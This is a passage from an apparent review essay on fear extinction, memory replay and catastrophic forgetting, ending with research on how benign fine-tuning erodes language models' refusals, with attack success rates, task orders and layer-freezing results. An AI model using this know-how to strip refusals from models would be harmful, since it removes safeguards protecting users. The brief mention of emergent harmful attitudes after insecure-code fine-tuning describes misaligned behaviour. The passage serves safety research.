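One day after extinction, the standard group froze less than either group that had received shocks during extinction, so a test at that point alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Gershman and colleagues had originally included a rat with no data from the 30-day test, which they removed in a corrigendum (2021). Their main result stood, but they also found that both groups shocked during extinction had frozen more the next day than at the end of extinction.

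### Why the order of shocks matters

The counting model in the worked example can't explain this result. It uses only the number of shocks and harmless tones assigned to each cause, and these totals are the same for the gradual and gradual reverse groups. Song and colleagues replaced the counts with an estimate of the chance of shock that gives recent trials more weight. With the learning rates from their simulations, a rat that assigned every trial to one cause would put that chance at 0.55 after the fifteenth tone in the gradual schedule and at 0.70 in the reverse schedule. The nine harmless tones that follow are therefore more surprising in the reverse schedule and more likely to start a new memory.

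To reproduce the results, Song and colleagues also had to assume that causes become less likely to recur as time passes, that animals tend to repeat their last response, and that between sessions animals keep only their most probable explanation of what happened. Without the last assumption, the model produced very little return of fear in the gradual reverse group. If that assumption is right, those rats should freeze less when tested soon after extinction, before they have settled on an explanation.

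This model ranks the three groups correctly but gets the size of the changes wrong. For example, it predicts no overall rise in fear in the gradual reverse group, but those rats' fear rose. Song and colleagues added assumptions until the model matched an experiment whose results they already knew, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The model can also reproduce an effect of spacing. In one experiment that Song and colleagues describe, fear returned less after nine harmless trials spread over three sessions than after nine in a single session. In the model, each short session ends while a single cause is still the better explanation, and the animal settles on it. But Song and colleagues had to lower the concentration from 0.2 to 0.05 to get this result.

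### Occasional shocks in people and other animals

Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tried the gradual procedure on 31 people, with a spider and a scorpion as signals and a blast of air as the aversive event. According to Song and colleagues, gradual extinction reduced the return of fear as measured by how strongly people startled, but made no difference to skin responses or to how likely people thought the air blast was. The benefit may therefore be limited to some expressions of fear, and the sample was small.

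Occasional reinforcement is a looser version of the same idea, in which the aversive event still sometimes follows the signal during extinction. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which it eliminated spontaneous recovery in people. In experiments with food, occasional rewards during extinction slowed later relearning, which suggests that the animals had lost some of the original association. When Song and colleagues scattered five shocks at random over the first 15 extinction tones in their model, a single cause became the more probable explanation. But rats in the gradual reverse group also received occasional shocks and their fear still returned, so occasional reinforcement may not reliably prevent fear from returning.

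Two older studies are evidence against a benefit from gradual extinction. Rescorla found that gradual extinction was less effective than standard extinction at preventing reinstatement. Song and colleagues suggest that the 0.5-milliamp reminder shocks in that study may have been too weak to act as reminders. This is plausible, because the test would then resemble Gershman and colleagues' one-day test, in which the gradual group also did worse. Kehoe and White gradually weakened the aversive event for rabbits instead of making it rarer, and the response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a gradual change in strength might still feel abrupt to the animal.

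### When gradual extinction backfires

Gradually weakening the shock before extinction can reduce the return of fear in rats. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, conditioned rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamps, then paired the tone with shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before stopping the shocks. For other rats, the shocks stopped without being weakened first. Two weeks after extinction, the gradual group froze less.

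In further experiments, rats that received the same weak shocks in scrambled order showed as much reinstatement as rats that had standard extinction. Rats that went directly from the strongest shock to the weakest showed as much spontaneous recovery as the standard extinction group. Weak shocks alone were therefore not enough to keep fear from returning, and the steady decrease in shock strength seems to have mattered.

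One experiment found the benefit for spontaneous recovery but not for reinstatement, and two found the reverse. Each group had only about eight rats, and a reviewer, in comments published with the preprint, called the evidence "compelling, if somewhat inconsistent". When Kennedy and colleagues pooled their six experiments, 46 rats given gradual extinction showed less spontaneous recovery than 47 others. The team did not separately measure whether the weakening shocks surprised the rats less than a sudden stop.

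Their last two experiments challenge the model they set out to test. In that model, only surprises about the shock can start a new memory, a process the researchers call state-splitting, so changing rooms should make no difference. But when conditioning took place in one room and extinction in another, gradual extinction led to more recovery than standard extinction. The same reversal occurred when three weeks separated conditioning from extinction.

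A broader latent-cause model can explain this if an unfamiliar place or a long gap also counts as evidence of a new situation. The weak shocks would then have taught the rats that the new situation was dangerous too, instead of revising the old memory. This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. It also limits the practical advice, because patients usually begin therapy long after the frightening event and in a different place.

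### A model in which extinction never reaches the tone

In *ConFER*, Rajagopal and Polk (2024) propose a model based on the brain's fear circuits that doesn't use surprise. Information about the tone goes directly to the amygdala and forms a strong link to fear that never decays. Information about the room takes a slower route through the hippocampus, and its links fade with time. Extinction builds a safety memory that only the room can activate. Fear therefore returns when the animal leaves the room or the room's link has faded. Rajagopal and Polk set the rate of fading so that recovery is complete after 21 days.

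In this model, extinction can't weaken the tone's own link to danger, so the model doesn't obviously explain why gradual extinction works. It also predicts that counterconditioning should last longer than extinction, because pairing the tone with a reward gives the tone a lasting positive link. After 21 simulated days, less than half as much fear returned with counterconditioning as with extinction. The human experiment described earlier counts against this prediction, because counterconditioning made no difference to the return of fear a week later.

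### When new data overwrite old learning

The Rescorla-Wagner and latent-cause models both predict that, for learners in general, how much old learning survives depends on how the new data differ from the old, not only on what the new data contain. If something marks the harmless period as different, such as a new room or a sudden end to the shocks, the learner can fit the new data partly by learning about that difference, so much of the old association survives. If the new data look like a continuation of the old, the learner has to change the association itself.

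This should apply to an artificial learner only if it can represent the difference. An agent that learns from errors and receives an input identifying its surroundings could assign part of the change to that input, as the rat in the example does with the room. Without such an input, the agent would lose the association, like a rat that perceives only the tone. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether fine-tuning suppresses a language model's refusals or overwrites them.

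An agent that gradually gets better at avoiding a danger passes it with fewer and fewer crashes, much as the gradual group heard the tone with fewer and fewer shocks. According to the prediction, if the agent doesn't take its own improvement into account, this kind of experience is the most likely to lower its estimate of the danger permanently. The comparison holds only while the agent still encounters the danger.

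Unlike therapists, who want new experience to overwrite the old fear, engineers need a learner to keep its memory of a real danger. But an intact memory is not enough to keep the learner safe. If shocks resumed in the room where its fear was extinguished, a rat whose old fear memory was intact would still sit calmly through the first tone. The shock that followed would bring the fear back, but that is too late if the first mistake is catastrophic.

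## Replay in the brain and the protection of old memories

Brains, like neural networks, can damage old memories when they store new ones. According to a leading theory, mammals limit this damage through replay, which reactivates past experience during sleep and pauses in behaviour. Replay could preserve an animal's memory of a danger it no longer meets, but only if the brain keeps replaying that memory. Rats replay the path to a place where they recently received a shock, but it is much less clear whether they keep doing so for months, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt it.

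### A fast learner and a slow one

In 1957, Scoville and Milner described H.M., a patient who had had large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue surgically removed on both sides of the brain. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. Older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of this kind of amnesia, the loss reaches back 15 years or more.

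Kim and Fanselow (1992) found a similar pattern in rats over a much shorter time. They paired a tone with shock in a chamber and later damaged the rats' hippocampus. Rats damaged within 24 hours showed no measurable fear of the chamber, while rats damaged later remembered it much better. The memory must have changed its form or location in the meantime, because waiting longer before the damage could not have helped if the brain had merely kept two copies of the memory, with the hippocampal copy fading faster.

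The same rats kept their fear of the tone. Hippocampal replay is therefore more likely to matter for remembering dangerous places than for remembering a simple warning signal. This fits the earlier evidence that the amygdala stores fear of a tone.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes a reason for this arrangement. In this theory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. Each time the hippocampus reactivates a memory, connections in the neocortex change a little, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

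The cortex has to learn slowly partly because single experiences are unreliable, and a low learning rate averages over many of them. Slow learning also gives other experiences time to correct any damage a new one does to shared connections.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues used a small network designed by David Rumelhart to demonstrate the problem. The network learned facts about eight living things, including that a robin is a bird and can fly. After 500 passes through these facts, it had grouped the birds, fish, trees and flowers by what they had in common. The researchers then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly.

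They did this in two ways, with the same learning rate. In focused learning, they trained the network repeatedly on the penguin facts alone. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the original training set, so the network kept training on the other animals and plants as well.

The network learned about penguins faster with focused learning, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything the penguin can, but its answers about the other birds became much worse. With interleaved learning, the network needed more presentations of the penguin facts, but it eventually learned them while its other answers barely got worse.

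The damage can be more severe when new facts contradict old ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then on a second list that kept the first word of each pair but changed its partner, as in "locomotive–banana". The network had an input indicating which list to recall, but it still lost almost all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second. People in a similar experiment still recalled more than half of the first list after they had stopped improving on the second.

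Giving each memory its own connections would prevent this interference, but the network, like a table of values, could not generalise, for example from robins to sparrows. In the theory, the brain avoids this trade-off because the hippocampus stores memories separately while the cortex stores them in shared connections.

Some evidence also suggests that focused learning harms real brains. McClelland and colleagues cite work by Merzenich, unpublished at the time, in which highly repetitive movements made neurons in sensory cortex respond more similarly, and the affected limb lost coordination. Exercises that mixed different movements could correct this in both monkeys and people.

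### Who supplies the old examples

In the penguin demonstration, the old facts survived because the researchers kept presenting them. The 1995 theory likewise combines replay of new memories with "ongoing exposure" to examples of what the animal already knows. A rat gets this exposure to food and familiar routes in daily life, but not to a danger it successfully avoids, so replay would also have to supply the old examples of that danger.

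In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory in a way that could help. They point out that replay does not have to match how often events happen in real life, because the brain can give more weight to experiences that matter for its goals.

Suppose a rat has stored 1,000 experiences, one of which is a shock. If it replays them all equally often, the shock makes up 0.1% of what the cortex learns from. If it replays the shock 50 times as often as each of the others, the share rises to 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. This protects the memory, but the cortex will overestimate how common shocks are if it treats the replayed frequencies as real. A similar tradeoff applies to how often the deep reinforcement learning agents described earlier draw crashes from a replay buffer.

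### Replay of a path into danger

Researchers can observe replay by recording place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when a rat is in a particular location. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in sequence. When it pauses or sleeps, they often fire in the same or the reverse order within a fraction of a second, mainly during bursts of fast electrical activity called sharp-wave ripples. Researchers can reconstruct the replayed path from the order of firing.

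Wu and colleagues (2017) recorded place cells in four rats on a straight track with a light zone and a dark zone. The rats first explored the track and strongly preferred the dark zone. The researchers then gave them two mild shocks at the dark end. When the rats explored again, they paused before the shock zone and turned around. Just before a rat turned, its place cells replayed the path into the shock zone. In a 2018 review, *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, Pfeiffer interprets this as the rat retrieving what would happen if it went on.

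The rats' place cells therefore represented a place the rats were avoiding. But only 26 of the recorded cells represented the shock zone, and the rats had recently been there. They also approached the zone before turning back, which an animal that avoids the whole area never does.

Fear may not be the only reason that replay entered the shock zone. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (2023) reproduces the effect with a simulated agent that tends to replay places it has experienced often. The researchers gave the agent the real rats' early preference for the dark zone, so this zone remained prominent in replay after the shock. An experiment could separate the two explanations by delivering the shock in a place the rats had hardly visited.

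### Replay of places that rats had stopped choosing

Two experiments with rewards also suggest that replay covers neglected places. In one, four rats ran a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The researchers restricted either food or water before each of 19 sessions. The rats mostly chose the arm with whichever they lacked, but their replay shifted toward the other arm. In 13 of 15 switches between hunger and thirst, replay shifted in the opposite direction from the rats' choices.

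The shift was already present while the rats rested before each session, so it was not a response to that day's choices. Preparing for the next session, when the other reward would be the scarce one, could explain a bias during the rest after a session, but not the bias before it.

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) used a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. Once a rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. The rat then had to find the new arm and keep returning to it. The researchers recorded four well-trained rats and examined replay before each choice.

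While the rats were searching, the arm that had held the previous reward accounted for about 20% of replays of distant places, compared with the 12.5% expected if replay were random. A statistical model that allowed for other influences estimated that being the previous goal roughly doubled an arm's replay. This extra replay lasted through at least two further changes of goal in all four rats, although the rats stopped favouring the arm within a few trials.

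Rats also replayed unrewarded arms more if they had not visited them in the last five trials than if they had visited them in the last one or two. This would help protect memories of avoided places, because the time since the last visit keeps growing. But the effect was weak. Among arms visited within the last five trials, recency explained only about 1% to 3% of the variation in replay.

Gillespie and colleagues found no sign that replay determined the next choice. Replaying the previous goal made a rat neither more nor less likely to go there, and the rats replayed the correct arm no less often before errors than before correct choices. The researchers conclude that replay maintains memories for later use. That conflicts with the idea that the rats in the shock experiment used replay to decide whether to turn back, though a rat at the edge of a shock zone may use replay differently from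 a rat choosing among eight harmless arms.

Neither reward experiment shows that rats keep replaying a danger they have long avoided. The arms the rats visited less often were harmless and could become useful again within the hour or the next day. An efficient memory system should keep memories of such places available even if it discards memories of places the animal will never enter again.

### Gain times need

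An influential theory of replay asks which memory an agent should replay now to earn the most reward later. Replaying a memory means using a past step to update the estimated value of an action, as a learning agent does with data from its buffer. In the theory, the priority of a memory is

priority = gain × need.

Gain is how much more reward the agent expects per visit to the state because the replay changes what it would do there. The agent compares its old and new choices using the updated estimates. Need is how many times it expects to visit that state, with later visits counting for less.

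The rule explains several patterns of replay in rats. Before a run, replay tends to go forward along the route ahead, where need is high. After a reward, it tends to run backward along the route the rat has just taken, where the new information could improve later choices. Rats show more backward replay after an unusually large reward and less when a reward is missing. Replaying a missing reward has little gain if the rat has nothing better to do, but replaying a shock has high gain because staying put is better than walking into it. In simulations of a track with a shock at one end, the agent therefore replayed the shock zone after the shock.

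Once the agent has learned to avoid the shock zone, replaying the shock changes no choice, so its gain is zero. Its need is also close to zero, because the agent is expected to visit the zone very rarely. This lack of replay matters if the agent uses function approximation, because interference can then erode the memory. The following example shows why the rule may not repair it.

### A corridor and a ledge

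Suppose an agent starts each trial in a corridor. It can stay there, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, or walk to a ledge. At the ledge it can turn back, for a reward of 0, or step forward and fall, for a reward of −1,000. The agent has learned to stay in the corridor and reaches the ledge only by a random slip, on average once in 100,000 trials. Over the next 100 trials, the expected number of visits is 100 to the corridor and 0.001 to the ledge. For simplicity, future rewards are not discounted, and each replay completely replaces the old estimate.

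Suppose learning elsewhere raises the estimate for stepping forward from −1,000 to +2. Replaying the fall would restore the correct estimate and make the agent turn back at the ledge, a gain of 1,000 per visit. But with a need of 0.001, this memory has a priority of only 1.

The agent can also replay an earlier walk from the corridor to the ledge. This update uses the best estimated value at the ledge, which is now the false +2. The estimated value of walking to the ledge therefore rises from 0 to 2, which is higher than the value of 1 for staying in the corridor. The apparent gain is 2 − 1 = 1, and the need is 100.

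| Memory the agent could replay | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fall, while the agent still remembers it correctly | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| The fall, after its estimate has drifted to +2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| The walk to the ledge, after the same drift | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The agent replays the walk first, which makes it prefer the ledge. Replay has spread the error to the corridor instead of correcting it.

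If the agent immediately recalculated how often it would visit the ledge under its new plan, the need would jump to 100 and the priority of replaying the fall to 100,000. It would then replay the fall before doing anything else and return to safety. In the theory's simulations, however, the agent learns from experience which states it tends to visit. The ledge's need would therefore stay low until the agent went there, and the agent would fall on that first visit.

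The example assumes that the agent's estimate at the ledge drifts while its other estimates stay the same. The theory's simulations did not include such drift, because they used simple, unchanging mazes in which an agent had no reason to forget. They also let the agent calculate the exact gain from replaying a memory before replaying it. A real brain would have to approximate this gain, and the approximation could perform better or worse on rare dangers.

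### What could keep a rare danger in replay

One remedy is to set a minimum need for dangerous states, whatever the agent currently plans to do. In the example, a minimum of 0.1 would give the fall the same priority as the misleading walk. This amounts to assuming that the agent will visit the ledge at least once in 1,000 trials, a hundred times as often as it really does.

Making the fall worse is less reliable. A penalty of 100,000 would also give the faded memory a priority of 100, but an intact memory would still have a gain of zero, because the rule counts only how much replay improves a choice, not whether it keeps a correct choice from getting worse. To protect the memory before it fades, the agent would have to compare its future choices with the ones it would make if it forgot.

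Brains may avoid the problem by not calculating need. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) models replay as a chain of memories that evoke one another through shared context. The model stores striking events, such as punishments and novel events, more strongly, which makes them easier to reactivate later. An animal would then replay a shock more often because it first stored the shock strongly, even if it never expected to return to the place.

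Surprise could have a similar effect. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) raises the possibility that replay favours events that were better or worse than expected, rather than rewards as such. Most earlier experiments could not separate the two, because rewards and surprises occurred together. If the brain permanently tagged a shock with its original surprise, it would keep replaying the shock. If it updated the tag as the shock became predictable, the shock would lose its priority for replay, as it does under the gain rule.

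Reward experiments suggest that memories of attractive outcomes may be replayed at the expense of others. In *Long-Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025), rats' replay during sleep was biased toward larger rewards. When people planned during an unpleasant task, brain recordings showed stronger reactivation of the goals they went on to choose. Neither result rules out replay of avoided dangers, but both fit a system that favors replay of where the animal is going.

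### From minutes to months

More recent experiments show that aversive learning changes the hippocampal map. In Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats learned to reach food while avoiding the maze arms where they received aversive stimuli. Some place cells changed where they fired, and these cells took part in replay more than the stable ones, although both groups were about equally active while the rats ran. This difference suggests that replay helps add new information about danger to an existing map. The study does not show that the rats kept replaying the dangerous arms once they had learned the task.

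A change in the map can outlast the avoidance. *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences* (2023) describes 14 rats that learned to avoid a short path to food after a shock and then went through extinction. From before the shock to after extinction, the rats' place cells changed more when the rats remembered the shock than when a drug had prevented them from learning from it. Some of the extra change could come from extinction, though, because rats that had not learned to avoid the path had no avoidance to extinguish.

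Most of this evidence is correlational, so replay of a shock zone could preserve the memory, or a strong memory could produce more replay. Clawson, Pickup and colleagues (2021) tested causation in *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles for fear memory consolidation*. They identified neurons in the visual cortex that responded to a visual warning signal and used light to silence them while the animals slept after conditioning. This disrupted the fear memory. Reactivation during sleep therefore helps store a new fear, at least for this kind of signal, but the researchers did not test whether an established fear needs further reactivation.

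A memory might not need replay to last. *Persistently Increased Expression of PKMzeta and Unbiased Gene Expression Profiles Identify Hippocampal Molecular Traces of a Long-Term Active Place Avoidance Memory* (2026) studied mice on a slowly rotating platform with a 60-degree sector where they received mild shocks. Mice learn to avoid the sector within a few half-hour sessions, and the memory can last for months. The study links it to a lasting increase in PKMzeta, an enzyme that helps keep connections between neurons strong. If such molecules can preserve the relevant connections by themselves, the memory may survive with little or no replay. The fear of a tone described earlier, which lasted 16 months without reminders, could also depend on stable connections.

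Separating these explanations would take a longer experiment than past replay experiments. Researchers could train rats to avoid a place, then keep them away from it for several months while they learn other tasks. During those months, once the memory was well established, the researchers would disrupt replay in half of the rats. If replay maintains avoidance, those rats should return to the place sooner than the others. Repeating the experiment without the other tasks would show whether replay protects the memory from new learning or from the passage of time.

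## How fine-tuning erodes refusals, and whether the loss resembles extinction

A language model that declines harmful requests may stop declining them after developers train it further on something harmless, such as code or school science questions. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually includes no examples of refusal. The loss looks like an agent forgetting a danger it no longer meets. But safety training also suppressed the model's tendency to answer harmful requests, so the return of that behaviour may have more in common with the return of an extinguished fear. Findings from animals lead to different predictions for the two cases, and recent experiments on models test several of them.

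### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, which teaches it about many subjects, including harmful ones. They then train it to follow instructions.

Developers then add safety training. In supervised training, they pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. In preference-based training, they give the model two replies to the same request and train it to favour the safer one.

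The resulting refusals can be repetitive. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but in over 20% of replies to harmful ones. One of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, began half of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

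Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence about something unrelated. It learned both within about 100 training steps. The two sentences produced similarly large gradients (58.6 and 54.4), which measure how strongly training changes the weights. Replies that explained what was wrong with the particular request produced a gradient of only 7.3, because they were closer to what the model would have written anyway. A model can therefore learn a stock refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary phrase, without learning what makes a request harmful.

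### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training even when the new data were harmless. A follow-up by Qi, Panda and colleagues, first released in 2024, traced the weakness to the first few tokens of the reply, where safety training has most of its effect. The opening usually determines whether the model goes on to refuse, as it does after an apology, or to answer.

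Suppose that a harmful request gives a score of 5 to the token that opens a refusal and 2 to the token that opens an answer. If these are the only options, the probability of a refusal is

1 / (1 + e^(2 − 5)) = 0.95.

Every example in the harmless fine-tuning data opens with an answer. Training on these examples raises the score for answering, and because the model uses the same weights for all requests, it can raise that score for harmful requests too. If the score for answering a harmful request rises from 2 to 6 while the score for refusing stays at 5, the probability of a refusal drops to 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 5)) = 0.27.

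The fine-tuning objective does not prevent this. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p(desired reply | request) over the new data. If those data contain no harmful requests, this average is the same whether or not the model would still refuse them. The line fitted without the crash had the same problem, since its training error was zero.

Fine-tuning on very little data can erode refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary instructions, which took 25 weight updates. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the rate to 0% for both models but did not protect them from the later fine-tuning. After the same 100 instructions, the Llama model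 complied with 85.7% of harmful requests if it had first trained on 256 extra safety examples, and 59.6% if it had trained on about 10,000.

Some researchers have attributed the loss of refusals to a few unusual fine-tuning examples whose updates conflict with safety. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the 100 examples with the least conflict, the attack success rate still exceeded 52%. They also decoded the model's intermediate layers to compare the scores for refusing and answering at each layer. After fine-tuning, the score for refusing still rose through the layers, but the score for answering rose earlier and ended higher, as in the worked example.

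This training was harsh, however, and the Llama model lost more than its refusals. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The Qwen model is better evidence of a selective loss, because its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Guo and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, the original Llama model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

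Zhang and colleagues trained models to refuse with either stock phrases or replies tailored to the request, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The tailored refusals eroded clearly less in only one of three comparisons. On Mistral-7B, the share of harmful replies rose from 24% to 87% with stock refusals and from 11% to 70% with tailored ones. The model with tailored refusals was safer at the end, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning on harmless data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose by 26 percentage points with stock refusals and 30 with tailored ones. In the third comparison, it rose by 38 points with stock refusals and 26 with tailored ones.

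### Three harmless tasks in six orders

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models with LoRA on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They tried all six task orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests after each task.

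Without any protective method, the average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the rate after the first, second and third task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B (52.1% at start) | Llama-3-8B (5.8% at start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
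| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |
| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |

Every sequence ended above the starting rate, and both models ended highest when science questions came last. Training Llama on these questions as the first task raised the rate only to 10.4%, while the two sequences that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. The damage a task does therefore depends on what the model has learned before it. Training on three batches of code alone also raised the rate, by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so erosion doesn't require a variety of tasks.

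When code was the last task, the attack success rate fell during that task in all four cases, by between 2.5 and 15 points, although the code data contained no refusals. The models may have started refusing some harmful requests again. Alternatively, training on code may have made their answers to harmful requests worse, so that fewer counted as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can produce incoherent text and that automated safety judgments are unreliable when they do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used an automated judge, with no human check of its errors. Counting refusals as well as harmful answers after every task would help separate the two explanations.

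The models also became less prone to over-refusal, the mistake of refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On a difficult set of such requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4% to an average of 12.3%, and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. This fits a general shift towards answering requests the models had been inclined to refuse, whether harmful or not.

The effect in larger models is less clear. The largest model Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested in the same experiment, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, eroded less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. Guo and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Erosion also occurs in other kinds of model, including the audio models in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), but it is uncertain whether those results are relevant to the question of size.

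Recent experiments suggest that a model's size doesn't guarantee its safety, though they tested for a different problem from the loss of refusals. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on code with security flaws, then looked for harmful attitudes on unrelated subjects. Among the open models, only the two instruction-trained ones with more than 200 billion parameters developed such attitudes consistently. But the study compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, which removes the effect of ordinary fine-tuning from the result. It therefore can't show how much harmless data weakens refusals in a large model.

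### Two ways to compare refusals with animal learning

The more obvious comparison treats refusal as fear. The harmful request is the warning signal, refusal is the learned response, and fine-tuning weakens it. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view without mentioning animals. It treats safety training as a first task and training on the user's data as a second, and attributes the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting.

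The alternative treats **refusal as extinction**. On this view, the original behaviour is answering the request, which the model picked up while learning to continue text and follow instructions. Safety training repeatedly presents harmful requests and trains the model not to answer them, much as extinction presents a tone until a rat stops freezing. Fine-tuning then brings the old behaviour back. Harmful compliance therefore corresponds to the rat's fear, and the developer, like a therapist, has to stop a suppressed response from returning.

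The predictions differ most if fine-tuning overwrites refusal in the first comparison, as new learning overwrites a network's old value estimates.

| | Refusal as fear, then overwritten | Refusal as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model to refuse | About as slow as the first time | Fast, because the lesson survives |
| What replaces refusal | Whatever the new data teach | The old behaviour, even if the new data contain none of it |
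| When refusal fails | As the new task is learned | Early, possibly before the new task is learned |
| Refusal in unfamiliar settings | Reliable, as fear tends to be | Unreliable, as extinction tends to be |

Fast retraining can be evidence that some of the refusal training remains. It can't by itself show which comparison with animal fear fits, because a fear that was masked but not overwritten would also return quickly.

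### Refusal after ten examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient. The model had refused every harmful request in their test before this training, and it refused none afterward. Training it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

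The data that removed the refusals in this experiment were not harmless, but Guo and colleagues found similar recovery after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 instructions, and 50 examples did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions.

Zheng and colleagues consider it implausible that new training could entirely wipe out safety training that typically uses more than 100,000 examples. They call such losses spurious forgetting, because the model keeps its knowledge and loses only the ability to apply it to the task. But neither experiment gave the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can learn a stock refusal within about 100 steps, so such a model might have learned to refuse almost as fast.

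An experiment by Zheng and colleagues has a better control. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and was still 96% for a copy taken at the end of the new training. Retraining could not have supplied the facts, because it never mentioned the people in the test.

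For safety, this suggests that a fine-tuned model may still be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but that fine-tuning damages its use of that distinction to refuse the harmful ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared each model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. After the three tasks, the difference between the two had shrunk proportionally less than the refusal rate. In Llama, the difference kept 88% of its size, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 64%. In Mistral, it kept 72% of its size, while refusals fell from 72% to 15%.

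Some of the refusal behaviour also survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues started the fine-tuned Llama model's replies with an apology and let it continue, without changing any weights. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version that had received 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version that had received about 10,000. The apology therefore worked much better after more safety training. The fact that apologies usually lead into refusals in ordinary text wouldn't explain this difference, though it might lead even a model with no safety training to refuse.

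### Which layers to protect

Freezing part of a model during fine-tuning can preserve its refusals. Zheng and colleagues repeated the obedience training but kept the layers nearest the input unchanged. The model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests when every layer could change, 79.6% with three layers frozen and 1.2% with six frozen. Freezing may have worked by keeping the model from learning the obedience examples, and the compliance rate alone can't rule this out.

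In the experiment with fictional people, freezing layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%. Accuracy on the new questions stayed above 99%, so freezing did more than block new learning. However, most of the loss remained, and freezing too many layers slowed the new learning.

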